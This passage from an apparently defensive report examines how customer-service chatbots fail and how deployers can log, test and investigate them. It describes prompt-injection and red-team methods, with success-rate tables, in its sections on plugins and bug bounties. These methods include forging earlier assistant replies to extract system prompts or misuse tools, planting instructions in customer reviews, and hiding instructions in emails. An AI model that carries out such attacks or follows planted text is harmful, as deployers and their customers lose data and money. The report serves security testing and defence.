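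In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product feature that relied on these audit records and happened to notice that some file access was missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could also cause the gap deliberately through the wording of a request. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without creating the usual audit record.

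Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and fixed it on 17 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same date. Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio says Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same flaw a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem, and this time the record listed the files.

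The fix doesn't restore entries missing from earlier logs. Korman believes that any organisation that used Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log, but nobody has published a count. The gap appeared by accident, which suggests it wasn't very rare. For the months before the fix, an investigator can't treat a file's absence from the log as evidence that nobody read it.

An organisation can look for such gaps by comparing its log with activity it already knows about. Adversarial tests are useful for this because the testers have notes of every message they sent and every action they triggered. If the notes list 300 attempts and the log contains 280, the organisation has to find the other 20 before relying on the log.

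### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the Act doesn't require an ordinary shop to log its chatbot's conversations. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, say differently.

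These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and even then the Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the log should make possible, such as spotting dangerous situations. A company that used a chatbot to screen job applicants would have to extend any 30-day deletion period, but it would still have to decide for itself which fields to record.

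The UK's voluntary code on AI security goes further for ordinary assistants and calls for operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. Data protection law gives organisations reasons both to limit logs and to keep them. The GDPR requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also requires them to report most data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, including the approximate number of people affected where possible. A shop without a log may not know how many customers' addresses a stranger saw.

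### The case for keeping less

A full log contains whatever private details customers typed, plus tool results, which can include details of an order that the assistant never mentioned in the chat. The more complete the log, the more an intruder gains by stealing it. If the software doesn't verify chat IDs, a fault that Pen Test Partners found in Eurostar's chatbot, one visitor may be able to open another's conversation without breaking in. Insiders are a risk too. Microsoft warns that Foundry traces may contain personal data, which anyone on the project with the log-reader role can view.

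Some organisations keep chat histories only briefly because they consider this safer. The University of Manchester announced in *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* that it would delete all Copilot chats after 30 days to avoid holding unnecessary information. A chat that a user deletes earlier remains available in the system for the rest of that period, so the university still has a month to investigate.

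In the United States, recording a chat can lead to a lawsuit. The law firm Wiley's *AI Chatbots* (2025) describes class actions under wiretapping laws in states including California and Massachusetts, in which customers allege that chatbots record conversations and let outside vendors read them without consent. In *Jones v. Peloton*, a federal court in California treated the chatbot vendor as a possible eavesdropper and let the claims proceed. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a federal appeals court rejected similar claims because it saw no evidence that anyone had intercepted messages in transit. The appeals court did not decide whether California's wiretapping law covers website chats.

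These cases concern an outside company's access to chats, which begins when the vendor's server receives the message. Deleting the log afterwards wouldn't undo that access. Telling users before their first message, and using a contract to stop the vendor from using chats for its own purposes, would probably address the complaint more directly than shortening the retention period.

Stored chats can also become evidence in unrelated lawsuits. The law firm Redgrave, cited by Office 365 for IT Pros, warns that if a record shows that Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side may demand those files. Lawsuits can override promises to delete chats. In its response to The New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI said it removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

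The company that holds the chats may also go bankrupt, and the chats may be sold. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said the winning bidder would get the platform and its user data, except data from users under 18. The sale still needed court approval. Customers tell a shop's chatbot less than people tell a companion, but they also never agreed to let the buyer of a failed vendor have their chats.

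### Keeping enough evidence with less private data

These objections are good reasons to limit a log, but they don't justify having none. A shop without records can't defend itself against a false claim or tell customers which of them an attack affected. A shop that keeps a log can reduce the danger by removing private details, storing the text separately from the technical log, deleting most of the record soon and restricting who can read the rest.

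The software should remove details that no investigation needs, such as card numbers and passwords, before it writes the log. If it also replaced every order number with asterisks, the refund log would no longer show that the complaint and the refund involved different orders, which is the evidence of the attack. The software should instead replace each order number with its own code and use the same code every time that number appears. An investigator can then see that the two orders differ without knowing which they are.

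The code has to depend on a secret key. A five-digit order number has only 100,000 possible values, so without a key, anyone who knew the method could compute the code for each value and look up the original.

For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the technical log. In the shop, a developer could then see that a refund call failed at 14:02 without being able to read the conversation. Two named employees could open the text, and the system would record each time they did. Neither of them should be able to edit or delete entries, since a dishonest employee might have approved the refund.

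Retention periods can follow from how long problems take to surface. Card companies typically let customers dispute a payment for about 120 days, so a 30-day log is too short for conversations that led to a refund, while a question about opening hours can go much sooner. The shop might settle on this schedule:

| Record | How long the shop keeps it |
|---|---|
| Text of conversations in which no tool changed anything | 30 days |
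| Text of conversations that led to a refund, an address change or an email | 180 days |
| Technical log without text: times, IDs, versions, tool names, outcomes | 13 months |
| Anything connected to an open complaint or attack | Until the case closes |
| Configuration changes | As long as the assistant runs, plus a year |

An attacker who only extracts other customers' addresses changes nothing, so the text of that conversation is deleted after 30 days. The shop can reduce the risk of losing this evidence by treating any lookup of somebody else's order as a change. It also needs someone to read the log, because some organisations keep logs that nobody reads. A simple automatic alert that compared the order number in each refund call with the logged-in customer's orders would have caught the refund attack on the first day.

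A reviewer can test the whole arrangement by picking a refund at least six weeks old from the payment system and asking for the conversation behind it. Starting from the payment matters because staff choosing from the log could only pick a conversation that was recorded. If staff can't produce the messages, the passages and the tool call within a day or two, they won't be able to do so for an angry customer or a regulator either.

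## What researchers measured on live website chatbots

Deployers rarely publish their risk assessments or logs, but anyone can open a public chatbot and see how it behaves. In a 2025 paper, Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied chatbot plugins on thousands of websites this way. Kaya lists the published version under the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

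The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for sites using any of the 17 plugins. They found 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, an increase of 68%. Two plugins have no August figure, and without them the increase is about 56%. The paper doesn't name the plugins. The most popular one was on about 7,600 of the April sites and the second on about 3,400, so a design mistake in either could affect a large part of the market.

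A website can have a chatbot plugin installed without a working chatbot. In an automated check, 76% of the chatbots using the most popular plugin worked, compared with 53% of those using the second most popular. The latter is a WordPress plugin, and many failures came from setup errors such as an exhausted quota.

Most of the sites were small. Only 7.5% of those found in August 2024 ranked among the million most visited domains, although the full list included the sites of local governments, universities and international airports.

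### Forged conversations on live sites

About 8,000 of the August 2024 sites, or roughly three in four, used one of the eight plugins that accept the browser's copy of the conversation without checking it.

The researchers tried to extract the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked 1% of the time. Adding a forged earlier reply from the assistant raised the success rate to 55%, and adding a forged system message instead raised it to 56%. At least one of the methods worked on 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%).

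The researchers didn't have the real prompts to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt. A model could have invented those sentences, but most of the extracted prompts were probably genuine, because 76% closely matched a template that the plugin's developer had published and 31% were exact copies.

The leaked prompts revealed few secrets, because site owners had mostly just changed the chatbot's name or tone, or added an address. About 5% of the prompts included instructions to collect personal details such as names and contact information, which then went to the plugin vendor and the model provider. A shop with such a prompt needs to cover this collection and sharing in its data protection assessment.

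None of the eight plugins' dashboards showed any sign of the forged messages. They displayed the original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it, and they left out system messages. With three WordPress plugins, the site owner could have found the forged text in the model provider's records, but only if they knew to look there. An owner who relied on the dashboard would see an ordinary question followed by a strange answer, and would probably blame the model.

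### Customer reviews and tools

When the researchers tried the 17 plugins on test pages, 15 collected text written by outsiders. To find out how often this happened on real sites, they randomly sampled 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbot at each of those 36 shops about a particular customer's complaint, and 13 answered with details from the review.

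Finding 13 shops in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share of roughly 8% to 21%. The true share may well be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The researchers also didn't test other ways for a stranger's text to reach a chatbot, such as guest posts and support threads.

The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13% is the share of shops that were exposed and doesn't show how many an attacker could have manipulated. A shop's owner can repeat the test in a few minutes by asking the shop's assistant about a review posted on the site. If the assistant quotes the review, people who write reviews can add text to the model's input.

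A site owner would have trouble tracing an attack back to a review, because the dashboards of 13 of the 15 plugins didn't show which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The researchers built a program that finds the user-written parts of a web page so that the plugin can skip them. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts and made one false identification, at a cost of about five cents a page.

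Tools were still rare in April 2025. The most popular plugin had introduced them that February, and the researchers found 144 chatbots with at least one switched on, about 2% of the sites using the plugin. The most common were web search (43 chatbots) and the appointment service Calendly (40). The researchers also found 42 chatbots with tools made by the site's own developers, some of which seemed to look up orders or recover passwords.

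The researchers could see this without sending a message because the plugin left the list of tools in the page's code. During a conversation, the plugin also sent the tools' raw output to the browser before the model processed it. In the fictional shop, that output could include parts of an order record that the assistant would never have mentioned. A reviewer can check for this by reading the network traffic from one test conversation.

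### The same attacks in the laboratory

Live sites differ in too many ways for researchers to tell which setting makes an attack succeed, so they built their own copy of a typical plugin. They gave it product pages from a water-bottle shop and ran it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers also compared three system prompts based on those found on live sites. The permissive prompt told the model to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits. The strict prompt forbade tasks outside that role, and the third also explicitly banned coding.

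The attacker tried to extract the system prompt, get the chatbot to write a computer program at the shop's expense, and misuse a tool that notifies staff in Slack to post a link of the attacker's choice in a channel the whole company reads. The researchers ran each combination ten times, so every figure below is an average over 110 runs.

| Aim | How the attack arrives | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt that bans coding |
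|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | Typed in the chat | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| | Forged as an earlier reply | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Get a program written | Typed in the chat | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| | Forged as an earlier reply | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Typed in the chat | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| | Forged as an earlier reply | 48% | 67% | 71% |

The strict prompts stopped visitors who could only type messages from getting the chatbot to write a program, and they made forged replies less effective for that purpose. They did not reduce misuse of the Slack tool, probably because the rules covered what the chatbot could discuss, and sending a notification was part of its job. When visitors forged replies, tool misuse became more common under the stricter prompts. The paper has no clear explanation for this increase.

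The averages for the Slack tool combine sharply different results across models. When the attacker only typed in the chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku and all three Gemini models misused the tool in every run, whatever the prompt. The other seven did so at most twice in ten runs. The paper's text reports misuse rates of 20% to 100%, depending on the provider, but its table shows 0% to 2% for OpenAI's models. A shop's risk therefore depended heavily on which model it used, and it had probably chosen that model for reasons other than security.

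The zeros in the table apply to only one wording per aim. The researchers wrote five versions, kept the one that worked best on a few models, and repeated it. In a smaller experiment with text hidden in reviews, blunter instructions sometimes worked about four times as well as the chosen ones.

That part of the study used a review containing instructions for the assistant to search the web for a rival brand and show the customer the results. When the plugin labelled the review as tool output, the attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs, depending on the system prompt and whether tags surrounded the review. When the plugin pasted the review into the system prompt, the attack worked in roughly 30% to 40% of runs.

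At least three of the 17 plugins paste retrieved text into the system prompt, and the most popular one probably does too. These four plugins were on about two-thirds of the April 2025 sites. Several of the more capable models were the most vulnerable with this design, perhaps because they follow the system prompt more closely. With that generation of models, a shop that upgraded its model but kept its plugin could have become easier to attack.

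The providers have since replaced all 11 models, and newer ones resist prompt injection better, so these percentages aren't a reliable estimate of today's risk. Upgrading the model doesn't fix the plugin flaws. If a plugin accepts the browser's version of a conversation without checking it, a visitor can still falsify it. The provider's interface can block part of the attack. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces allowed only one system message and usually returned an error if a visitor added another, but they still accepted forged replies.

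The researchers also had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to add rules such as using only the preset channel and topics. This reduced attack success by 40% to 75%. The conference's reviewers said it was unclear how well such defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Hard-coding the channel and permitted topics in the function would be more reliable.

### Exposed agents and weak identity checks

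Larger organisations often build their assistants on platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which the plugin study didn't cover. In 2025, Zenity searched for these assistants and found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents reachable from the internet, according to its newsletter post *Pwn the Enterprise*.

Customer-service agents have to be reachable by customers, so being reachable isn't a fault in itself. The count doesn't show how many of the agents held private data, had powerful tools or would have followed a stranger's instructions. It is also hard to turn into a rate. Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* cites Microsoft's figure of over 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio, but one organisation can have many agents, most of them internal.

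A later search covered more platforms and found tens of thousands of publicly accessible agents, thousands of which required no login, according to a conference summary of a talk by Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026), *Total Recon*. Zenity sells protection for such agents, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Microsoft has the opposite interest, but its *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) describes a similar problem, listing agents without authentication and agents shared with a whole organisation among common misconfigurations. Authentication is on by default, so somebody had turned it off for the agents that lacked it.

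Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, provide some evidence of what an attacker could do with an exposed agent. Counts of exposed agents don't show this. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research by De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, that earned more than 50,000 dollars "in just a few weekends".

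Many of the flaws were failures to verify a user's identity. Some agents accepted an email's sender address, which can be forged, as proof of identity and then disclosed account data or acted on the account. In other cases, the chat limited how often someone could guess a verification code, but the company's automated phone line had weaker checks. De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number.

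An attacker will choose the weakest channel, so a reviewer who has tested only the chat window should list every other channel that reaches the same account and compare the identity checks on each. For example, the fictional shop might require a login on its website but let anyone change an address by email.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also found agents that treated comments in a public forum as company policy, the same weakness that Kaya and colleagues found with customer reviews. One comment mentioned a discount code that didn't exist, and the agent later cited the comment to customers as a source. Human approval didn't always help, because an email can contain instructions that the agent reads but the employee's mail program doesn't display. The employee approves what looks like a harmless request, and the agent follows the hidden instructions.

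The article doesn't give the number of companies De Ceukelaire tested or the attempts that failed, so we can't tell from it how common these flaws are. But each bounty means that a company reviewed the report and judged the flaw worth paying for, which is evidence that most demonstrations lack.

### How vendors responded

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told all eight affected plugin developers about the forged histories. Four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server, which fixed the problem for all its customers without any of them having to act.

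The developer of the second most popular plugin left the flaw in place, saying that some customers' workflows rely on being able to modify messages, but added a logged warning when the software detects a forged message. The developers of the other six either didn't respond or hadn't fixed the flaw by the time the paper came out. Based on the April 2025 figures, about 5,700 sites, nearly a third of the total, used one of the seven unrepaired plugins.

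The researchers warned the developers of the two most popular plugins about text from outsiders, such as reviews, but neither acted. One possible reason is that a chatbot that reads the whole page is easier to sell, because a shop can set it up without writing anything.

Developers' responses to more conventional faults were also mixed. One promptly stopped showing the system prompt to visitors. Another plugin had exposed the site owner's OpenAI access key in the browser, where anyone could copy it and run up the owner's bill. Its developer only partly fixed this, even after a reminder. In *Taking over AI chatbots*, a separate review of WordPress chatbot plugins, Robinson reports a flaw that let a visitor plant code in the chat log, which would run when an administrator opened it. The developer fixed the flaw, but a shop that starts reading its logs needs to test the log viewer as well.

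The large companies' responses to Zenity's reports in 2025 varied just as much. Microsoft blocked the attack on Copilot Studio and paid $8,000. Salesforce said its engineers already knew of the flaw in its sales assistant and were working on it, but closed the case without giving a date. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, called the problem a known issue and advised users to review what they connect to it. Google marked a flaw in Chrome's AI assistant, described in the Intigriti article, as "Won't Fix".

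A deployer therefore can't assume that a reported flaw has been fixed. When it asks a vendor about a published problem, it should request the date of the fix and then repeat the test.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outside scan can't show whether a site owner has a risk assessment. One of the 13 shops whose chatbot read reviews may have considered the danger and accepted it because the chatbot had no tools, but the scan results would be the same if nobody had thought about it.

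Scans also miss most assistants for staff, which require a login, and assistants that companies built themselves. These may be more secure than a plugin on a small shop's website, because larger companies can afford security specialists. These assistants also tend to have access to more data.

Much of a chatbot's system is hidden from outside researchers, even on a public site. Kaya and colleagues could see that a chatbot had a tool for looking up orders, but not whether the tool checked who owned the order, and testing this could have changed real records. They also tried to identify the models behind live chatbots by asking when their training data ended, but gave up because many chatbots answered with dates from the site's own documents.

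Outsiders also can't tell how often attackers use these weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both searched public web pages for planted instructions. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These searches can find planted instructions, but finding out whether an assistant read them and what it did next would require the deployer's log.

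## What reported incidents show about missing checks

Outside scans can find weaknesses, but only incidents show what happens when a customer, a journalist or a thief encounters one. Seven incidents from 2022 to 2026 left enough evidence to work out which check would have found the fault. In two, the assistant gave wrong answers. The other five involved faults in the software around the model, such as a guessable password or a missing identity check.

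### Wrong answers at Air Canada and in New York

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

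An Air Canada employee later admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words". But when the dispute reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

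An employee who knew the fare rules could have found the error by asking the chatbot about each discount and following the links in its replies. One question might have been enough, because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada never told the tribunal how it worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the ruling leaves open whether it used AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service bots still chose from prewritten replies. The case is therefore better evidence of who is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer than of how often language models give one.

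The case also matters for record-keeping. Moffatt proved what the chatbot had said with a screenshot. Separately, the adjudicator accepted Moffatt's figure for the discounted fare because the airline was in the best position to provide evidence of the price and hadn't done so. A deployer that can't produce a conversation log, or explain why it has none, risks similar treatment.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023 to answer questions about city rules and services, is a clearer example of a model failure. According to Stanley and Lettie, its replies conflicted with city policy even on basic topics, so a user who followed them could have broken the law or missed out on a right. A city official had cited the Air Canada case as an example of what a government service could not accept.

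The city responded by adding a disclaimer to the website and describing the launch as a period of testing. A disclaimer may persuade some people to check answers, but it doesn't correct them. The missing check was a list of test questions, with answers agreed in advance by the departments responsible for each rule. Since the errors concerned basic topics, even a short list would probably have exposed some of them. The wording of each question would have had to vary, as in any test of a language model.

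### Password resets on Instagram

In March 2026, Meta announced a support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems, according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). On Instagram, it could send password reset links to users who were locked out. Attackers asked it to send the links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. They could then log in to any account that lacked two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. Meta notified 20,225 people, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026).

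Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The system had not properly checked that the email address given in the chat matched the one on the account. Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users verify their identity.

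According to Meta, the attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot, as press reports said they did, because a genuine owner who was locked out would make much the same request. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but its explanation fits its promise to fix the address check in the recovery system before relaunching the tool.

A tester could have found the fault by calling the reset function directly with one person's account and another person's address. The fictional shop needs the same test for its address tool. An alert for links sent to unregistered addresses could also have caught the attack early. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total averages up to 460 accounts a day over those 44 days.

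Meta's figure is an upper bound because some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners. Meta also said it didn't know what personal information the intruders had viewed, if any. Its records evidently let it list suspicious resets but not establish what happened after each one.

### A forgotten test account at McDonald's supplier

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through a website called McHire. Its assistant, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. The vendor is Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site for a few hours, as they describe in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

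They tried prompt injection, but Olivia seemed to be limited to preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and got in by entering "123456" as both username and password. This gave them control of a test restaurant, which held no real applicants. But the server returned any applicant's record to a logged-in user who changed the record number in a request. The records included names, addresses, phone numbers and tokens that gave access to the applicants' chats.

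Carroll and Curry reported that they could reach the data of more than 64 million applicants. Their own test record was numbered about 64.2 million, so the estimate may count people who applied twice as two applicants. Paradox replied that the researchers had viewed only five chats with candidate information. Both figures can be correct, since the first is for records within reach and the second is for those the researchers opened.

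In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox said that nobody else had used the test account and that it "should have been decommissioned". The last login before the researchers' was in 2019. The company disabled the password within two hours of their report and confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the faults. Paradox called the problem an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen many passwords from a Paradox developer that same June. Paradox said few of them still worked.

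An inventory of logins should have revealed an account with no current purpose, and a request for another person's record would have exposed the missing permission check. However, Paradox's annual penetration tests had missed the account. The company had also announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When Krebs on Security asked how that was possible, Paradox said it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. A franchisee could therefore have checked the vendor's certificates without learning about the test account.

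### The access tokens behind Salesloft's Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies could connect it to their customer records in Salesforce through OAuth tokens, which let one service access another without a password. In August 2025, attackers obtained these tokens and used them to log in to Salesforce as Drift. They exported large volumes of data from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

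Each stolen token carried the access that a customer had granted to Drift, so the thieves didn't need to message the chat agent. Tests of its replies could not have revealed the danger.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. The investigators first believed the theft was limited to those connections, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

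A tool inventory could have reduced the damage from the theft at Salesloft, though no check by a customer could have prevented it. The inventory would have listed what each token could read, which might have led the customer to narrow that access, and would have shown staff which keys to cancel on 19 August. A limit on how many records the connection could export in an hour might also have helped, since a chat agent that looks up one visitor at a time should rarely need to copy a whole database.

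### Faults in Lenovo's and Eurostar's chat windows

Lenovo's customer support assistant, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2025 researchers found that they could use prompt injection to make its reply include web code that the browser ran instead of displaying as text, an ordinary web flaw called cross-site scripting. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), the code could steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, and might have given an attacker a way into company systems. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

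A conventional web test would have found this fault if the tester had treated the model's reply as untrusted input. The tester only has to get a harmless piece of code into a reply and see whether the browser runs it. The window that support staff use needs the same test.

Eurostar's chatbot had a similar fault, but the researchers demonstrated less. The chatbot answered travellers' questions, and City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that customer information remained behind a login. Pen Test Partners found that the server properly checked only the latest message in a conversation, so a visitor could alter the earlier ones. Kaya and colleagues had found much the same weakness in website plugins. Pen Test Partners also got the chatbot to reveal its instructions and display web code. But CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*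 classifies the code fault as "self-XSS", meaning the code ran only in the researcher's own browser.

Hackread reports that Eurostar did not answer the first warning about the flaws, sent in June 2025, and later had no record of it after outsourcing its process for receiving such reports. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the researchers were told at one point that their actions could be seen as blackmail. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

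In a post on mldangelo.pages.dev, an employee of Promptfoo, which makes a rival testing tool, disputes that most of the findings were vulnerabilities. The employee points out that Pen Test Partners never showed access to another customer's data or an unauthorised action. This is a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, since a visitor who manipulates a chatbot without tools or private data mostly gets odd replies. But the same unchecked history would matter much more if Eurostar later let the chatbot change bookings, so the fault belonged in a risk assessment even at a low rating. A tester could have found it by sending an altered conversation directly to the server. A test message to the address for security reports would have shown whether anyone read them.

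### Leaks of stored chats in autumn 2026

Several incidents from autumn 2026 involved companies that store or process data for others. In November, Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in the workplace software Notion. The breach affected Notion users who had probably never dealt with Fireworks AI.

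A month earlier, researchers at Cybernews had found an open storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Some of the logs were customer-support conversations about sex dolls. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor copied the files.

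Attackers can breach a supplier without reaching the chats. *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems* (Arghire, 2026) reports that thieves took data from internal systems at Genesys, which makes customer-service software, but that its customer platforms were not affected.

For the Fireworks and 302.ai leaks, the most useful check for a deployer would be to list every company that receives its conversations, why each one receives them, and when each one is due to delete them. The list can be longer than most readers of a chatbot's privacy notice would guess. Although a deployer can't inspect a supplier's storage settings, it can test whether the supplier deletes a conversation on time.

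### Model failures and ordinary faults

Ordinary security faults played a part in five of the seven main cases. They were the whole problem in the Instagram, McHire and Drift incidents, and a perfectly obedient model would not have prevented them. At Lenovo and Eurostar, they combined with prompt injection. In the Air Canada and New York cases, the problem was what the assistant told people, though Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model.

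The two cases with confirmed attackers, Instagram and Drift, both belong to the first group. One reason is that a missing permission check can let an attacker into thousands of accounts in the same way, while an attacker who manipulates a model has to find wording that works. Similarly, the tester at McHire failed with prompt injection but got in immediately with an old password.

SRLabs, the security firm behind Rehme and colleagues' research, reports the same pattern from its own work. *AI Security* states that the easiest way into the AI deployments the firm tested "has been ordinary", such as a debugging feature left on, a service account with too much access or a token the assistant shouldn't have had. The page advertises the firm's services and gives no count. Two of the three examples also resemble the single case Rehme and colleagues described, so the page adds only a little to the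 evidence.

Wrong answers may be common even if few are reported. Moffatt claimed 880 dollars and waited 15 months from the conversation to the ruling. Most customers who lose a smaller sum because of a chatbot will probably complain once, accept a voucher or give up, so their cases never become public. If every harmful reply were counted, model failures might easily outnumber security breaches, although each failure would usually affect only one person.

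### How incidents become public

How a case becomes public affects what kind of failure it appears to show. Meta had to notify state authorities because personal data was at risk, so its case came with dates and a count of affected users. New York didn't have to notify anyone each time its chatbot misstated a rule. Researchers found the faults at McHire, Lenovo and Eurostar, whose assistants were all open to the public. A fault in an internal assistant is more likely to stay private unless an employee discloses it.

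Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database, which is built from news reports, and found 135 incidents involving chatbots or language models. They kept 52. Because they were studying harm from generated text, they left out cases that concerned only breaches of account security. That rule suited their question, but it would exclude the Drift theft and include the MyCity chatbot. A reader who treated the 52 cases as representative of all chatbot failures would conclude that models cause nearly all of them.

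Security companies publish cases that help their business. In July 2026 Rein Security announced that it had found a chain of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). The finding may be correct, but a company has little reason to announce that it examined ten assistants and found nothing. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such announcements without knowing how many assistants were examined.

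Commentary on a case can be just as selective. Communications of the ACM reports that Paradox set up the McHire test account in 2019, long before the current rush to deploy AI. Yet SC Media's *McDonald’s ‘McHire’ chatbot records accessed via ‘123456’ password* quotes the chief executive of the software company MineOS calling the case a "stark reminder" of what happens when companies rush. Pressure to launch may explain other cases, but Paradox had six years to close this unused account.

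Hindsight also makes the missing test look obvious. Before the attack on Instagram's assistant, checking whether it sent links to unregistered addresses was one of many possible tests, and the bug was in a separate code path that a tester of the chat might not have thought to include. The McHire case shows that a fault can remain even when a company has penetration tests.

Even if every affected deployer had lacked a particular check, this wouldn't prove that the check works. Suppose 80 out of 100 deployers have no tool inventory, and an inventory has no effect on security. About eight in ten incidents would still occur at deployers without one. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare incident rates at similar deployers with and without the check, and the published cases don't provide the data to do this.

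The evidence is better for checks that test the fault directly. If a tester calls Instagram's reset function with the wrong address and receives the link, the fault is certain, whatever other companies do. The case for broader measures, such as inventories and alerts, depends more on judgement. The last column of the table gives a reason each check might still have failed.

| Incident | What failed | Missing or inadequate check | Why it might still have failed |
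|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | A wrong answer about refunds | Compare replies with the written fare rules | The tester might not have asked about claims after travel |
| MyCity, 2023–24 | Wrong answers about city rules | Ask questions with agreed answers, in several wordings | No list covers every rule, and replies vary |
| Instagram, 2026 | No proper check of the email address | Call the reset function with somebody else's address; alert on unregistered addresses | The tester might have tried a different code path |
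| McHire, 2025 | An old password and no permission check on records | List every login; request another applicant's record | Annual penetration tests had already missed the account |
| Drift, 2025 | Stolen tokens with access to customer records | List what each token can read; limit exports | The theft began at the vendor, and narrower tokens would still have exposed some data |
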